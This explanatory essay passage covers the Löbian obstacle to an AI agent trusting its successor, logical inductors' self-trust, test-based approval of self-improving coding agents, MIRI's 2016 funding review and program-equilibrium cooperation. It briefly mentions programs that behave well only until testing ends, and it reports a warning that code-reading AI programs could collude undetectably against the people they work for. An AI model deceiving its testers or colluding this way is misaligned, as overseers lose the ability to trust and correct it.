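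The parent could use a stronger theory than its successor. If it adds the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to T, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can't trust another one that uses T. A parent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each about the theory below it, can have only a hundred generations of successors, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Starting from an infinitely high level doesn't help, because every strictly descending sequence of these levels ends.

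Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. In the first, each agent trusts the next one's theory on a condition that arithmetic can check for each generation but can't prove for all generations at once. The condition for generation n is that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. This keeps the theories consistent, but the first agent can prove that the condition fails for some generation, so it believes that set theory is contradictory. The second adds to the theory an unknown number that limits trust in successors and drops by one with each generation. The number can be as large as one likes, but it isn't clear what believing in it would mean for an agent.

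Trusting a successor without any such safeguard leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it assumes that its later self will do so, it can leave the button alone today. If it reasons the same way every day, it never presses the button. According to Demski and Garrabrant, any successful theory has to avoid both problems, and the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough.

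Other researchers have changed the logic itself. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds "assertibility" to arithmetic, and agents act on what is assertible instead of what is provably true. Weaver's systems can, in effect, verify their own soundness. He found self-modification harder than letting one agent approve another's judgement about a particular action, and suggested that a machine might have to leave some of its code unchanged.

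*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects theories of knowledge and belief that don't involve arithmetic. If an agent can form sentences about itself, three assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. The assumptions are that the agent believes B whenever it believes both A and "if A then B", that it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and that it believes every theorem of its own logic. Many standard models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy include all three. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle.

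### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

An agent that doesn't insist on proof might escape the obstacle. A heuristic estimator that trusted itself would respond to an argument that a convincing argument exists, without seeing the convincing argument. Christiano and colleagues say they can't properly investigate this kind of self-trust until they know more about how an estimator would work. There is already a theorem about self-trust for logical inductors.

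Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a weaker property. An inductor's price for a claim today approximately equals the expected value it assigns to its later price. Suppose the claim "this program keeps the pressure below the limit for a trillion steps" costs 60 cents today, and the inductor predicts that more computation will move the price to either 90 cents or 10 cents. It must then assign the higher price a probability of about 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6.

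This isn't yet trust. A reasoner could give the claim a probability of one half while being certain that its later self will give it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average is right, but the reasoner expects its later self to get every answer wrong. Trust requires something closer to

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

which means that if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would give φ a probability of at least about p now. In the example, an inductor that learned only that its later price would be above 85 cents would raise today's price to at least about 85 cents, without seeing the reasoning behind the later price.

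As written, the rule fails for some sentences about the inductor itself. Let φ be "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learns that the later price will be above 50 cents, it should give φ probability 0, because φ is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by blurring the condition, so that it counts as partly met just above p and fully met from p + δ, where δ is a small positive number. They prove the blurred rule for any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list, with an error that shrinks towards zero. The later day can be as far off as one likes, provided the inductor can work out which day it is in a reasonable time.

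An inductor can also learn to trust a theory stronger than its own. If set theory is consistent, an inductor that works in Peano arithmetic comes to expect that set theory won't produce a contradiction within any computable number of steps. A parent that relied on proofs could trust only weaker theories.

However, the theorem solves only a small part of the problem for an agent deciding whether to switch on a successor. It concerns the later beliefs of the same algorithm, and the successor may be a different program. Even a successor with excellent beliefs could use them to pursue something the agent doesn't want. Logical inductors don't make decisions, and their beliefs aren't guaranteed to be reliable by the time the agent has to choose. The agent also has to compare switching the successor on with leaving it off, and if it is already nearly certain that it will switch the successor on,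 its estimate of the alternative may be as unreliable as in the five-and-ten problem.

### Judging the successor by its record

Demski and Garrabrant note that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. The agent could therefore apply the environmental treatment to its successor, testing it like any other machine and recording the results.

Engineers building self-improving systems now test changes instead of proving that they are beneficial. The Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design, changed its own code only when it could prove that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Godel Machine*, which describes a self-improving coding system, says such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. The Löbian obstacle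 doesn't arise because no agent has to trust a theory.

But a test record supports only limited conclusions. If a successor passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand cases. Over a million decisions, that allows up to about 1,000 failures. This bound also holds only if the later decisions resemble the tests, and a more capable successor will probably face situations its parent could not have tested.

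Choosing the best of many candidates makes the record even less reliable. Suppose a parent tests 1,000 versions of itself on 100 problems, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The best version will typically solve about 66 by luck, but only about half of new problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they select for it. Testing the winner on new problems corrects this particular error.

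Other forms of Goodhart's law are harder to detect. Demski and Garrabrant write that a measure can work well for weak systems and then fail for stronger ones with little or no warning. A large enough search may also turn up programs that behave well only until testing ends.

One partial remedy is to select less aggressively. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a set of options that people trust on average. If scores are wrong by c on average, the chosen option's expected overestimate is at most c/f. For example, if the average error is 0.1 points and the quantilizer chooses from the top 1%, the limit is 10 points. But a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, so the protection may last only one generation.

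Recent systems have had problems with tests even when the aim is only to write better code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report that an agent's score on coding problems is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that self-improving agents stop improving once they have learned everything a fixed set of tests can distinguish, and announces a method that lets them continue. Better tests may fix both problems, but neither result shows that a test can certify a successor much more capable than whoever designed it.

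MIRI thought developers would need to understand how a system reasons as well as how it performs. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) calls reliable abstract reasoning a crucial part of alignment and doubts that people can ensure it without a principled account of how the system reasons. He was replying to reviewers who doubted that MIRI's research would provide one.

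### The 2016 review and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, examined MIRI's research in 2016 before deciding on a grant. MIRI chose five of its recent papers and results for review. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the work, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A member of the foundation's staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

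Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

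Open Philanthropy recommended a single grant of $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for funding MIRI at all included MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, the shortage of other researchers in the field, and doubts about its own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

The review also came too early to assess logical induction properly. MIRI had not yet written up the result and had asked the foundation to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Christiano and a member of the foundation's staff wrote reviews after MIRI presented the result to them.

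Two advisers doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. One argued that a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use. The other expected real agents to reason heuristically and use logic only when it helped. Soares agreed with most of the first argument. He wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based", and that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". But it was studying how a reasoner can reason well when it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, which Soares expected any general intelligence to have to do.

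He didn't accept that relying on heuristics avoids the problem. If a heuristic approximates a method that can't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. For example, a neural network can't correctly predict what a program will do if the program reads the network's prediction and does the opposite, even though the network contains no axioms.

In the same exchange, an adviser suggested a simpler way round the obstacle, which was to give an agent enough extra axioms to trust some large finite number of successors. Soares replied that this treats a symptom. MIRI had no plans to run agents that reason in arithmetic, and studied the obstacle because it showed that the best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves.

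Another objection, from an adviser, is harder to answer. The papers guarantee that a reasoner will eventually find certain patterns, which is more a sign of its power than of its safety. A system that misses a pattern could be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. The objection also applies to much of logical induction, though the self-trust theorem is closer to what the adviser wanted because it concerns whether a reasoner can rely on its own conclusions.

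Soares thought two other disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. He expected it to be harder to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. *Darwin Godel Machine* and similar papers describe self-improving systems that use language models and test scores, which suggests that research like MIRI's did not change the field's direction. This evidence doesn't show that such systems will be easy to align.

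In *Learning and logic*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano raised a more basic doubt: it wasn't clear to him that a clean theory of logical uncertainty exists. He wrote that researchers already had a "mediocre" theory, and that it was no longer obvious which further theorems they should want. This seemed bad to him, but certainly not fatal, and he chose to look for methods that could keep up with machine learning. He knew what an effective method would have to do, and expected work on one to teach researchers more about the clean theory than work on the theory would teach them about effective methods.

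The list of requirements for logical uncertainty partly answers this, since it specified which theorems to look for and logical inductors met most of the requirements. The remaining goals for trust in a successor are less precise. Demski and Garrabrant ask for results about more useful kinds of agent under weaker assumptions, but they also say nobody yet knows what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious.

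### Work since the review

In May 2016, MIRI had already announced a second research agenda, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning, to run alongside the first. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a further $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual amount the foundation had declined to recommend in 2016. In February 2019, the foundation recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

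By 2019, Demski and Garrabrant treated trust in a successor's reasoning as one part of a larger problem they call robust delegation. That problem also includes giving the successor the right goals, keeping it open to correction, and supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. An agent that builds a successor often can't state its own goals exactly, and the successor may discover that those goals are inconsistent. A logical inductor's self-trust doesn't help with either difficulty.

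In 2025 and 2026, several groups outside MIRI were working on related questions. Kosoy's group continued to develop its theory of learning agents, ARC worked on estimating what neural networks do, and Meulemans, Hutter and their colleagues studied agents that predict themselves.

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* also revives the idea of successors that come with proofs, in a more modest form. It argues that progress in software verification and language models makes self-modifying programs worth reconsidering, provided each modification carries a proof. The obstacle arises only when a parent has to trust proofs it hasn't seen, so it doesn't affect a parent that checks a finished proof about a specific change. It would return if a modification replaced the proof checker and the parent had to show that everything the new checker accepted would be true.

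### Judging another agent's program

A program that can read another agent's code is in much the same position as a parent reading its successor's code. In his September 2026 survey, *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine considers the first case, in which Löb's theorem makes trust possible instead of blocking it.

Suppose two copies of FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, face each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let φ be "both cooperate". Arithmetic can prove that if φ is provable, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, φ is therefore provable, and both cooperate. Löb's theorem doesn't help the parent with the chemical tank in this way, because a proof that an action is safe doesn't make it safe.

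A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed that two copies of FairBot still cooperate if they search only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, with a small chance of acting without a simulation so that the process ends. Levine notes that supporters of this approach consider it more robust.

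Levine suggests that a program could use a logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates" instead of waiting for a proof. Suppose two trading programs can join a venture that pays each of them $10 if both join. A program that joins alone loses $5, and one that stays out gets nothing. If the other program joins with probability p, regardless of what this one does, joining is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) dollars, which is positive when p is above one third. A program that requires proof would stay out if its search ran out of time, while one that used a price of 70 cents (p = 0.7) would join, expecting to gain $5.50.

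An agent can trust the price most when it meets many similar programs and soon learns what each of them did. But a parent may replace itself only a few times, and it may not get the chance to learn from handing control to a bad successor. Levine also warns that programs able to read each other's code could use that ability to collude against the people they work for, in ways those people can't detect.
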